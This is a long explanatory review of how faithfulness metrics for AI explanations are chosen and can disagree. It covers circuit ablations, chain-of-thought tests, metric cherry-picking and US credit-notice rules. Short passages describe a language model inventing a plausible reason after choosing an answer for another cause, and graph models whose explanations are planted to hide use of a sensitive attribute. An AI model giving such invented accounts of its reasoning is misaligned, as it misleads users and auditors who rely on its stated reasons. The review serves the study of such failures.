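| Ablation | What replaces the activation | What the circuit still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | Work out that a name comes next, and pick the right one |
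| Mean | The average activation over a set of prompts | Pick the right name |
| Resampled | The activation from another prompt, such as one with three different names | Pick the right name, despite signals from the other prompt |

Mean and resampled ablation keep information that is the same in every prompt, which here includes the fact that the answer should be a name. Zero ablation deletes this information and can also put the network into states it never normally enters.

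In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the GPT-2 circuit and found that its score depended heavily on the details of the test. The original test gave 87%. Other reasonable tests gave scores above 100%, meaning that the circuit gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model did, or below 0%, meaning that it put the wrong name ahead. Resampling tended to give lower scores than mean ablation, and cutting individual connections gave higher scores than switching off whole components.

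The order of averaging also affected the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the differences first gives 2.5 / 2.5, or 100%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The original researchers averaged the differences first, and Miller and colleagues got much higher scores when they computed the percentages first. Some single prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, so the average can look good even when the circuit doesn't behave like the model on many prompts.

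These choices can also change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny hand-built model that reports what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. The circuit needs this connection under zeroing, which destroys the information, but not under resampling, which replaces it with an identical copy. Earlier researchers had tested three circuit-finding algorithms that used resampling, but had compared the results with the circuit needed under zeroing, and the algorithms seemed to make mistakes. All three gave perfect results when they worked with individual connections and were compared with the circuit needed under resampling.

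### Preserving performance or matching the model

Some components work against the right answer. A circuit that leaves them out may do the task better than the full model, and whether this should count in its favour depends on what the circuit is supposed to explain. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark covering four tasks and five models, found that researchers used "faithfulness" for both aims, so they split it into two scores. Both start from

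$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ the full model, $C$ the circuit and $\varnothing$ the model with every component ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit and the full model have the same logit difference. With $C_k$ the circuit containing a proportion $k$ of the model's connections, the scores are

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

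The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a circuit preserves or improves the full model's performance, so higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, so 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues estimate both from ten circuit sizes, ranging from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them.

Suppose a model has three components that add 5, 1 and −2 points to the logit difference, for a total of 4. The circuit with the two helpful components scores 6 points, so $f$ is 1.5. The circuit with the two largest effects, 5 and −2, scores 3 points, so $f$ is 0.75. The first circuit wins on performance, but it is 0.5 away from the full model, while the other is only 0.25 away. The same happens over all sizes, joining the points with straight lines:

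| Order of adding components | $f$ with 0, 1, 2 and 3 components | CPR (high is good) | CMD (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most helpful first: 5, 1, −2 | 0, 1.25, 1.5, 1 | **1.08** | 0.42 |
| Largest effect first: 5, −2, 1 | 0, 1.25, 0.75, 1 | 0.83 | **0.33** |

The benchmark contains reversals of this kind. On multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1 8B, a method that selects individual neurons scored better on CPR than one that selects connections (1.87 against 1.05), but worse on CMD (0.33 against 0.14, where lower is better). These scores compare methods, not two fixed circuits, because Mueller and colleagues added the most helpful components first for CPR and those with the largest effects first for CMD. They recommend CPR for finding the components that support a behaviour, and CMD for explaining everything the model does to produce it.

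As with attributions, a method scored better when it used the same baseline as the metric. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2, a fast gradient-based method had a CMD of 0.03 when its search used the same type of ablation as the test, and 0.29 when it used mean ablation. But in a small model trained to contain a known circuit, mean ablation was slightly better at finding the right connections, scoring 0.78 against 0.73. That is only one model and a small gap, but it suggests that the large advantage on GPT-2 came partly from matching the test. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later competition built on the benchmark, in which participants improved further on its scores for finding circuits. The choice of metric thus influences which methods researchers develop.

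### Errors and backup components

A circuit can match the full model's score and still leave out something important. If three components contribute 4, 3 and −3 points, the first one alone gives the model's total of 4. On another prompt, the contributions might be 4, 3 and −8. The model's total is then −1 and its answer is wrong, but the circuit with only the first component still gives the right answer.

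*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) proposes a check that would catch this. It compares the circuit's answers with the model's answers, separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. The one-component circuit would agree with the model on the first prompt but not on the second. The check matters most to a developer trying to find out why a model makes mistakes.

Another gap is that a circuit may be enough to produce a behaviour without the model depending on it. The two credit bureaus were an example among input features, and the same can happen inside a model when other components compensate for a missing one. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) therefore adds a score called "kill", which measures the damage from ablating the circuit itself, much as comprehensiveness does for input features. The best value is 1. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026)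 has a similar test called completeness, but it reports how much of the behaviour is left, so the best value is 0.

The two tests can disagree on real models. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting language models to languages with little training data, compared a circuit with another set of attention heads in a Llama model. On several languages, zeroing every head outside the other set preserved more accuracy than zeroing every head outside the circuit. But zeroing the other set itself did much less damage than zeroing the circuit. The paper suggests that the other set may have scored well because the model had spare heads for the task, or because zeroing removed heads that were interfering.

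According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), experimenters in most studies keep every outgoing connection of the chosen components when testing a circuit. This can make the circuit look better than it is, because the components can use connections that the circuit-finding method never selected.

### When the better circuit gets the lower score

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test of circuit metrics in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* They compared circuits of equal size, made by swapping components in and out of known circuits. For most tasks, they measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts, always with resampled ablation. Then they checked whether the circuit that did better on this test also had the better score on a standard faithfulness metric, which is based on how closely a circuit's output probabilities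 match the model's.

The faithfulness score often failed to pick the better circuit. In one task, the model has to complete a range of years with a later year, and the test counted valid completions. The score ranked the worse circuit higher in 4.4% of pairs with resampling and 53.4% with zero ablation. In those zero-ablation cases, the circuit it ranked higher gave valid answers 25.5 percentage points less often on average.

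The 53.4% mainly shows how much results from the two types of ablation can differ. It doesn't prove that zero ablation is wrong, because Geng and colleagues used resampling to decide which circuit was better. Zero ablation requires the circuit to do more, so a different circuit may be better at that larger task.

The results with resampling on both sides avoid this problem. Four automated methods were used to find circuits in ordinary language models. Depending on the method, the worse circuit scored better on faithfulness in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, but the average loss in these cases was 0.9 to 2.0 points. Each test used 100 prompts with three replacement prompts each, so on a task with one answer per prompt, one point is a difference of three runs in 300. Some of these reversals may be noise.

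To find a cause, Geng and colleagues took 100 pairs in which the wrong preference persisted on new prompts and restored the original activations at some of the replaced connections. This reversed the preference in 96 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that had used resampling. A real activation from a different prompt can therefore disrupt a circuit, just as pieces of other photographs disrupted image classifiers. The search tried up to 50 sets of connections for each pair and counted the pair as reversed if any one set worked. The result shows that replaced activations can cause a wrong preference, but not what share of wrong preferences they cause.

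### Explanations that a model writes

A language model can also explain its answers in ordinary sentences, which are harder to test because a sentence has no fixed list of features to remove. Suppose a language model gives "recent trouble managing debt" as the reason for refusing the first loan applicant. If this means only missed payments, zeroing them lowers the applicant's score by 6 points. If it also covers the cards at their limit, zeroing both still lowers the score by 6, but if it covers recent credit applications as well, zeroing all three lowers it by 10. Evaluators therefore have to decide which features the explanation refers to before they can compute its comprehensiveness.

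Many metrics instead alter the explanation and check how the model responds. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, scored explanations from four language models with two such metrics. One metric averages three tests:

- The model writes questions based on the explanation, then judges whether the explanation contains enough information to answer them.
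- The model rewrites the explanation to support a different answer, then answers the original question with the new version in front of it. It passes if its answer changes.
- The model names five words that were important to its answer. It passes only if it recognises that too little information remains once they are gone, with a higher score if removing single words is enough.

The other metric uses only a stricter version of the rewriting test, in which the model must make as few edits as possible and its answer must change to the intended alternative.

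On ECQA, a set of common-sense multiple-choice questions, the two metrics gave opposite results for 48.3% of explanations on average, ranging from 35.8% to 54.2% depending on the model. The average over all six datasets was 50.4%. Dhaini and colleagues also used the scores to select worked examples for prompts. On maths problems, compared with random selection, examples selected by the three-test metric lowered the accuracy of one model, Mistral-7B, by 6 points, and examples selected by the rewriting metric lowered it by 41 points.

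The disagreement rate is hard to interpret, however, because it depends on how many explanations each metric passes. If two unrelated metrics pass shares $a$ and $b$ of the explanations, they will disagree on a share $a(1-b) + b(1-a)$. This is 50% whenever either share is a half, but 30% if the shares are 25% and 10%. The three-test metric gives a score between 0 and 1, and Dhaini and colleagues counted scores at or above the 75th percentile as passes. About a quarter of explanations should then pass, but at least 158 of Mistral-7B's 250 explanations for maths problems did, so many scores must have been tied at the cut-off. On those problems, over 90% of the disagreements were explanations that passed the three-test metric and failed the other. A different cut-off could have removed many of these disagreements, so a correlation between the original scores would be more informative.

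Neither metric directly tests whether the explanation describes what produced the answer. Suppose a model picks option A because it comes first, then invents a sensible reason. If someone rewrites the reason to support option B, a model that reads well will probably choose B, and the test will then count the invented reason as faithful. The question-writing test is weaker still, since it only checks whether a text can answer questions based on that same text. The keyword test relies on the model to list the important words, and that list is itself an unverified explanation. Dhaini and colleagues acknowledge that these metrics don't directly reveal the model's hidden reasoning.

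### Training a model towards one metric

Tests are somewhat easier for a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The model can use this text to reach its answer, so experimenters can change the text and see whether the answer changes. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, studied six metrics:

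| Metric | What the experimenter does | What counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Early Answering | Cuts the reasoning short | The original answer becomes less likely |
| Filler Token | Replaces the reasoning with meaningless symbols, such as dots | The original answer becomes less likely |
| Adding Mistake | Inserts an error and lets the model continue | The original answer becomes less likely |
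| Paraphrasing | Rewords the first part and lets the model continue | The answer stays the same |
| CC-SHAP | Compares which input words mattered for the reasoning and for the answer | The same words mattered for both |
| Unlearning | Trains the model to forget the knowledge in one step | The answer changes |

As in feature attribution, the choice of baseline for missing text can affect the score, and substitutes can hide what the model relies on. Cutting the reasoning short gave Llama-3.1 8B an average score of 0.121 on the same science questions, while replacing the reasoning with dots gave 0.155. If the model can also recall the answer from memory, damaging the reasoning may not change the answer, even if the model normally uses that reasoning. Sun and colleagues suspect this happened with Adding Mistake on the science questions, many of which depend on recalling facts.

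Their framework, FaithMATE, tests whether improving a model on one metric also improves it on the others. For each question, they sampled several chains of thought, scored them with one metric, and trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one. They did this with three models on science questions and logic puzzles, using every metric except CC-SHAP for training.

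Among the four metrics that alter the written reasoning, training on one improved another in 45 of 72 cases on the science questions and 51 of 72 on the logic puzzles. If the direction of change were random, about 36 of 72 cases would improve. The metrics therefore have something in common, but a gain on one does not guarantee a gain on another. The average gains were small, mostly between 0.01 and 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1. Training on Unlearning improved the other metrics more often, in 47 of 55 cases.

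The clearest conflict was between Adding Mistake and Paraphrasing. Training on Adding Mistake made the Paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases. For Llama-3.1 8B on the science questions, it nearly doubled the Adding Mistake score, from 0.097 to 0.191, but moved the Paraphrasing score from −0.022 to −0.038, further from its ideal value of zero. Sun and colleagues suggest this happens because Adding Mistake rewards a model for reacting to changes in its reasoning, while Paraphrasing rewards it for staying the same when only the wording changes. In principle, a model could do both by reacting only to changes in meaning, but training on one metric doesn't reward it for distinguishing those from changes in wording.

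Sun and colleagues don't claim to have shown which metrics are valid. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, concludes that no single metric is sufficient for every task and application.

A researcher can improve a feature attribution without changing the model, but FaithMATE trains the model itself. A higher score may therefore mean that the model now relies more on its written reasoning, not that it describes its old way of answering more accurately. A developer might welcome that change in a future model, but an auditor would still need to know whether the model already in use had given its real reasons.

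## In what sense the choice is subjective

Two sound metrics can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, so people often call the choice between them subjective. The implications depend on what they mean by "subjective". If the choice were a matter of taste, nobody could criticise a lender for picking the metric it liked. More data would end the disagreement if measurement error were the cause.

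### Four meanings of "subjective"

Questions about distance can be subjective in the same four ways as questions about faithfulness:

| Meaning | Example with distance | Example with faithfulness metrics | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A matter of taste | Preferring the prettier of two equally long roads | Preferring compact heat maps to scattered ones | Nothing needs to |
| Dependent on values | Placing a clinic to shorten the average journey or the longest one | Designing explanations mainly for applicants or mainly for regulators | An argument about whose interests matter most |
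| Left open by the concept | Measuring along the road (14 km) or in a straight line (9 km) | Asking whether the output needed a feature or whether the feature would have been enough | The purpose of the question |
| Prone to measurement error | Reading 14.3 km from a faulty odometer | Estimating a score from too few altered inputs | Better instruments or more data |

The choice of metric depends mostly on its purpose, just as a driver needs the distance by road and a radio engineer needs the distance in a straight line. Both distances are correct. Measurement error affects many published scores, but it can't fully explain why metrics disagree, because they also disagree about the lender's model with two credit bureaus, where every score is exact. Taste matters only when the reasons for preferring each metric don't settle the choice.

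Values often, but not always, influence the choices that the concept of faithfulness leaves open. For example, a developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs to know which inputs the model ignores, and people with very different values could agree on which test would identify those inputs.

### The argument from an incomplete specification

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the concept of faithfulness leaves the choice open. Their reasoning comes to this:

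1. Faithfulness is the accuracy of a claim about the model's behaviour.
2. An attribution or rationale does not fix its own claim. A list of words could mean that the prediction depended on them, or that they would support it on their own.
3. Each metric supplies a claim through its choice of altered inputs, of what counts in the explanation's favour, and of how to combine the results.
4. Neither the model nor the data shows which claim somebody meant.
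5. Whoever chooses a metric must therefore justify the claim by the explanation's purpose.

The fourth step is mostly implicit in their paper, but the conclusion depends on it. Small models support it well. Anyone can work out every output of the four-feature model, for which three explanations each scored best on a different metric, but knowing all the outputs still doesn't show which explanation is best.

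Shanklin and colleagues use a distinction from social science measurement theory to classify this disagreement. People can contest the concept itself, as they do with fairness and privacy. For faithfulness, one side might require the model's internal computation to run through the named features, while the other asks only that removing them lowers the score. People who agree on the concept can still specify it differently for different uses. People who agree on an exact quantity can use rival indicators of it, such as two ways of approximating the same distribution of altered inputs. When people contest the concept, they need to argue about it; when the specification is incomplete, they need to look at the intended use; and when they use rival indicators, they need to check whether the estimates converge.

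Shanklin and colleagues think the eight metrics they studied are different specifications of one concept. All eight evaluate an explanation using the model's scores on the original and altered inputs, so they share a standard of accuracy. Each keeps its exact ranking when rewritten in the common template, which suggests that the metrics define different quantities rather than imperfectly estimate the same one.

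The shared standard is weaker evidence than it seems, because the template covers only metrics that work this way and excludes ROAR and circuit tests. A wider selection might have included real disagreement about the concept, so Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales.

### Behaviour, reasoning and what readers assume

The first step assumes that faithfulness concerns behaviour, but Jacovi and Goldberg describe it as accuracy about the model's reasoning process. They found that many evaluations connect the two by assuming that models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This assumption can fail, for example if one lender's program calculates each score from a formula and another looks it up in a table that the formula produced. The two programs give the same output for every application, so any metric based only on inputs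 and outputs will rate an explanation as equally faithful to both. But someone who wants to know how the programs reach their outputs needs a different explanation for each.

Anyone who defines faithfulness by reasoning would therefore reject the first step as it stands, but that wouldn't make choosing a metric easier. Researchers who test circuits inside language models face the same kinds of choice.

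The second step is also open to challenge, because a method's formula gives its numbers an exact meaning. For example, occlusion's 6 for missed payments means that setting them to zero lowers the applicant's score by six points. But if that meaning were the claim being tested, every correctly calculated attribution would be perfectly faithful, and a benchmark could test only the arithmetic. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) criticise LIME for this circularity, because its inventors never defined which features it should highlight and the algorithm itself became the definition of importance.

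A better version of the second step is that the formula fixes a claim, but often not the one readers rely on. Few applicants who see "missed payments: 3" will think of an average over the 24 orders in which four features can switch. Shanklin and colleagues point to a later paper in which Jacovi and Goldberg call the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" and propose to complete it with the causal story that people attribute to the explanation. Researchers could ask readers what that story is. The answers would supply some of the evidence that, according to the fourth step, the model and the data lack, but readers may disagree with one another or believe something that no attribution can support.

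An evaluator can also avoid choosing by reporting how accurate an explanation is under each claim. This suits a researcher who is studying a method, but it doesn't help a lender who has room for only a few reasons on a credit notice.

### Defining the problem formally first

Haufe and colleagues think the field has worked in the wrong order, inventing algorithms first and looking for uses afterwards. They want researchers to define the problem formally and then design methods that solve it. Their main evidence is suppressor variables, which are inputs that help a model although they carry no information about the answer on their own.

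One of their examples involves blood pressure and age. Suppose a disease raises blood pressure and is equally common at all ages, but healthy blood pressure rises with age, following the formula 100 + age/2. A good model would subtract the healthy value:

$$s = \text{pressure} - (100 + \text{age}/2).$$

A model gives a 60-year-old patient with a blood pressure of 150 a score of 20. Changing only the age on the record to 40 raises the score to 30. But a real 40-year-old with the same illness would have a blood pressure of 140 and would also score 20. The score therefore depends on age when we edit that one field of the record, but not when we compare equally ill people of different ages.

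Removing age makes the model's predictions worse, so removal metrics give higher scores to explanations that mark age as important. Haufe and colleagues argue that such metrics are therefore unfit for many of their intended purposes. They propose that a method should call a feature important only if it is statistically associated with what the model is meant to predict. Gradients, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients can all break this rule.

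This is a serious objection to using faithfulness metrics to discover the causes of a disease. It doesn't refute Shanklin and colleagues, because the proposed rule concerns the relation between age and the disease, whereas faithfulness concerns the model. A developer deciding which inputs to delete needs to know that the model uses age, but the same attribution would mislead a physician looking for risk factors.

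Haufe and colleagues' own procedure still requires the choice, but at an earlier stage. Its six steps are to find out what people need to know, turn that into a formal problem, design a method, analyse it mathematically, test it on data with known answers, and only then improve qualities such as robustness. They accept that different needs lead to different notions of a correct explanation, and that no single explanation could serve a regulator, a physician and a developer. They also acknowledge that it is hard to prove that a formal definition captures what people wanted, so they recommend seeking agreement in interdisciplinary teams.

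Making the choice early still has a large advantage, because it can reveal that a question can't be answered from the available data. Haufe and colleagues cite work on advising people how to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. In general, such advice requires perfect knowledge of how the inputs cause one another, which observational data alone can't provide, whichever faithfulness metric is chosen.

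### Could one kind of metric simply be right?

Some researchers think mathematical rigour settles the choice. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) contrasts "formal" explanations, which have precise definitions and guarantees, with methods such as LIME and SHAP, which lack formal guarantees of rigour. A common formal definition of an explanation is the prime implicant, a set of feature values that guarantees the output whatever the other features are, and that loses this guarantee if any value is removed.

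A guarantee is valuable, but it covers only the claim in the definition. In the two-bureau model, the change of address and either bureau's bankruptcy report together guarantee a score of 12. Both pairs satisfy the definition, which gives no reason to prefer either. Formal definitions can also conflict. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* compares the explanations built into some popular models with prime implicants. The two match on some tasks, but in general the built-in explanations can be less informative, and they often don't fit accepted notions of faithfulness.

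Another proposal, in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025), calls an explanation strictly faithful if no change to the rest of the input alters the output and every change to the explanation does. No set of features passes this test in the two-bureau model. To prevent outside changes from altering the score, a set must contain the change of address and at least one bureau's report. But removing one report never alters the score while the other remains in the input, so any such set fails the second condition.

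For practical use, Azzolin and colleagues replace the strict test with the harmonic mean of a sufficiency score and a necessity score, which stays low if either is low. Measuring both as simple shares of the applicant's 12 points gives these results:

| Features named | Share kept when only these remain | Share lost when these go | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bureau reports | 0.83 | 0.83 | **0.83** |
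| Bureau A's report and change of address | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

The two reports have the higher combined score. The other pair would score higher under a weighted average that gave sufficiency more than 80% of the weight. Someone who combines the metrics therefore has to choose how much each claim counts instead of choosing between the two claims.

### When a perfect score is worthless

Azzolin and colleagues also argue that faithfulness is sometimes the wrong thing to optimise. They study graph neural networks, which process items joined by links, such as the atoms in a molecule. Many of these networks are designed to be injective, meaning they never give two different inputs the same internal representation, so every atom and bond affects the result at least slightly.

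They prove that when such a network classifies a whole graph, the only strictly faithful explanation is the whole graph. A network that predicts whether a molecule is toxic and one that predicts whether it dissolves in water would get the same explanation for the same molecule. The explanation is perfectly faithful but doesn't show what either network learned.

The proof is a strong argument against demanding perfect faithfulness, but a weaker one against seeking faithfulness at all. It depends on counting every change in the output, even a one-in-a-million change in probability. Azzolin and colleagues note that a smaller explanation can be more informative if it only has to be faithful enough. The proof also does not cover networks in which one part selects a piece of the graph and another predicts from that piece alone.

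Jacovi and Goldberg reached a similar view five years earlier. An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information, and a determined critic can always find an input where it fails. They therefore asked for graded measures to show when a method is "sufficiently faithful" for practical use, perhaps only for certain tasks or kinds of input. How much error is acceptable depends on the use. A developer looking for ideas can tolerate more error than a judge deciding whether to detain someone.

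### Why it does not follow that anything goes

Evaluators can choose which claim to make by choosing the specification, but once the specification is fixed, the score is a matter of fact. An explanation that names only bureau A's report has a comprehensiveness of exactly 0 under zeroing, whoever calculates it and whatever result they hoped for.

Some specifications are also worse than others, because a metric can fail to test the claim that somebody chose it for. Azzolin and colleagues want an explanation to include all the relevant links in a graph and only those. They prove that three common necessity metrics ignore how many irrelevant links an explanation contains. Consider an explanation that names one relevant link, and a padded one that adds nine irrelevant links:

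| How the metric removes links | Chance of removing the relevant link, short explanation | Chance of removing it, padded explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All the named links | 100% | 100% |
| Each named link with a 30% chance | 30% | 30% |
| Exactly one named link | 100% | 10% |

Only the metric in the last row penalises padding. Azzolin and colleagues confirmed this on a trained network by comparing explanations that covered 30% and 90% of the links. A metric that deletes links independently scored them 18 and 21 out of 100, so the padded explanations did slightly better. Their own metric, which deletes a fixed number of links, gave 54 and 34. The older metrics are defective for this purpose, though they could still show whether a group of links matters as a whole.

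*GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) reports a more alarming failure. Some graph networks that produce their own explanations can predict as well as possible while giving explanations unrelated to how they reach their answers. Most faithfulness metrics can miss this, including when someone has planted the explanations to hide the use of a sensitive attribute. The paper introduces a metric that detects it. Whatever the purpose, someone who needs a faithful explanation could not justify preferring a metric that rates these explanations as faithful.

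A specification can fail because its metric doesn't test the intended claim, because the claim doesn't suit the purpose, or because the data can't support the claim. Several specifications may avoid all three problems. A reasonable person could then choose any of them, but would have no grounds for calling the others mistaken.

### Choosing the metric that flatters

The remaining freedom is a problem when the person choosing has an interest in the result. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) tested how much a self-interested researcher could gain by choosing only among settings common in the literature. They used a version of the deletion metric with 18 combinations of settings: three numbers of pixels to remove at a time, three replacements for the removed pixels (two kinds of noise, and blurring), and attributions with or without rescaling.

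They then searched for the combination that most favoured each of three explanation methods. On 500 small chest X-rays, any of the three could win:

| Settings chosen to favour | Layer-wise relevance propagation | Gradient | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No particular method | **21.31** | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | **43.53** | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Gradient | 25.86 | **19.61** | 19.99 |
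| KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | **19.55** |

Lower scores are better within each row. The trick did not always work, since on 100 ordinary photographs the gradient stayed in first place whichever method the search was meant to favour.

If three methods were equally good and each of the 18 combinations ranked them at random, a given method would come first at least once with probability $1 - (2/3)^{18}$, or about 99.9%. The true chance is lower because real settings resemble one another, but a researcher who tries all 18 combinations and reports only one can still easily find a flattering result.

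Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest averaging each method's rank over all the combinations. This makes it harder to benefit from a single lucky setting, but someone still has to choose which combinations to include, and adding or dropping a rival method can change the ranks. The average also didn't settle which method was best. Across four datasets, layer-wise relevance propagation scored 0.29 and KernelSHAP 0.31, a tiny difference compared with the variation between settings.

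Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, explain that this freedom does most harm in adversarial settings. When a team debugs its own model, everyone wants the most informative explanation. But a bank that refuses a loan has a reason to give an explanation that the applicant can't contest, and it can choose the explanation method, its settings and the data it uses for comparison. In one small example, comparing a person with their own population group instead of with everybody moved almost all the importance from one feature to another.

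Disclosing the metric's specification limits this freedom. Azzolin and colleagues (2025) prove that, for some models, changing which alterations a metric allows can move a score by as much as its scale permits. They conclude that a bank that certifies its explanations as faithful must disclose which alterations its metric allows. An outsider can then see which claim the bank tested, object if it doesn't suit the purpose, and recalculate the score if the bank also gives access to the model.

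Disclosure doesn't reveal the settings the bank tried and abandoned, unless the bank has to report those too. It also doesn't limit the bank's choice of model. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on the same medical data. The two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but even when they made the same prediction for the same patient, SHAP could explain it differently for each model. A bank could also change how its model responds to unrealistic inputs without affecting any real applicant, and removal metrics often rely on such inputs.

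Bordt and colleagues go further and argue that even full access to the code and training data would not help an examiner identify the correct explanation, because no correct one exists. They think an examiner who can query the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test its decisions directly, for example for discrimination. This is good advice for an examiner, but a refused applicant usually can't run such tests.

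The argument that no explanation is correct also holds only while the claim has not been fixed. If a regulator fixed the claim, the altered inputs and the reference baseline before the bank saw any results, which of two explanations scored better would be a matter of fact. The bank could then influence the result only through the model itself, which is harder to do but also harder to detect.

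## How the application scenario narrows the choice

United States law partly determines what a lender must claim in an explanation. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give refused applicants the principal reasons or tell them that they can ask for the reasons. The wording and purposes of this duty are on record, so credit notices are a good test of how far a scenario can narrow the choice of metric and baseline.

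### What a credit notice has to claim

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, also publishes an official interpretation of it. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may name only factors the system scored, and may not leave out a principal reason. It must give the real reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness. There is no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to say how a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough.

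Under these rules, a lender can't choose reasons by how convincing they look, because the real reason may look odd. Conditional draws are also a poor basis for a notice. In the earlier income example, Shapley values with conditional draws gave half the credit to monthly income, which the model never used. Confusing two versions of income would do little harm, but the same calculation could lead a lender to cite an applicant's age because age correlates with a factor that the model does score.

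The law around these notices has changed recently, but the duty itself has not. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders must give specific reasons even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify the reasons accurately. A second circular, in 2023, dealt with lenders that use AI and rely on the checklist of reasons in the agency's sample forms. The CFPB withdrew both in May 2025, among 67 guidance documents. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) describes the withdrawal as not necessarily final.

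The CFPB also amended Regulation B in April 2026, with effect from July 21. The Government Accountability Office's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) lists changes to the rules on disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, but none to notices. Shanklin and colleagues also conclude that the notice requirement and its official interpretation still stand. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that two organisations sued over the amendments in October. Lenders have therefore lost some guidance about complex models, but they must still give accurate reasons.

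### A bank's procedure for picking reasons

Researchers at Wells Fargo, a large US bank, have proposed a way to pick the reasons, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, start from a model that estimates an applicant's probability of default. They convert the probability $p$ to log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, and proceed as follows:

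1. Choose a reference applicant whom the model would approve.
2. Combine closely related inputs, such as several measures of late payment, into one factor.
3. Calculate each factor's Shapley value for the log-odds, as in the first loan case but with the approved applicant's values in place of the four zeros.
4. Give the factors with the highest values as the reasons.

The second step can change which reasons the notice gives. Nair and colleagues tested the procedure on a simulated dataset of 50,000 customers with ten inputs. For one refused applicant, the two inputs with the highest values were the number of accounts at least 30 days overdue (1.85) and the total amount overdue (1.71), so a two-reason notice would have given almost the same reason twice. When the inputs were combined into five factors, late payment had the highest value (4.48) and length of credit history the second highest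 (1.79).

A lender can't get these figures by adding up the values for single inputs. The values for the three measures of late payment add up to 4.55, not 4.48. The value for credit history also rose from 1.57 to 1.79, although it was a factor on its own both times. Combining inputs also makes the reasons vaguer. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* gives the example of a factor for revolving credit, which can't show whether the applicant's problem is high use of the available credit, a high balance or a low limit.

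Shanklin and colleagues worked out which faithfulness metric the procedure implicitly uses. With $m$ factors and a notice $N$ that names $k$ of them, picking the highest Shapley values gives the same notice as maximising

$$\mathrm{Faith}(N) = \operatorname*{corr}_{D \sim \kappa}\Bigl(s(x) - s(x^{\setminus D}),\; \frac{|N \cap D|}{k}\Bigr), \qquad \kappa(D) \propto \frac{1}{\binom{m}{|D|}\,|D|\,(m-|D|)}.$$

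Here $D$ is a random group of factors that the software resets to the reference applicant's values, and $s$ is the log-odds of default. A notice scores well if the log-odds fall furthest when the group contains many of the factors the notice names. This is a version of faithfulness correlation that gives extra weight to very small and very large groups. A lender has to justify its choice of reference applicant and of the weighting $\kappa$, which affects how factors share a joint effect.

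### Which approved applicant to compare with

Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference applicant close to the approval threshold. The notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, so the comparison should be with what approval required. One of the CFPB's two example methods compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the minimum. Congress also meant the notices to educate applicants. For that, applicants need to know where they fell short of qualifying rather than how they differ from an ideal customer.

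The Wells Fargo illustration shows how much this can matter. Its reference applicant has favourable values on every input and a 1.6% probability of default, while the model approves anyone with a probability up to 25%. One refused applicant had a probability of 29.4%. In log-odds, the applicant was at −0.88, the threshold at −1.10 and the reference at −4.12. The applicant missed approval by 0.22, but the notice would explain the full gap of 3.24 between the applicant and the reference, about 93% of which lies on the approved side of the threshold.

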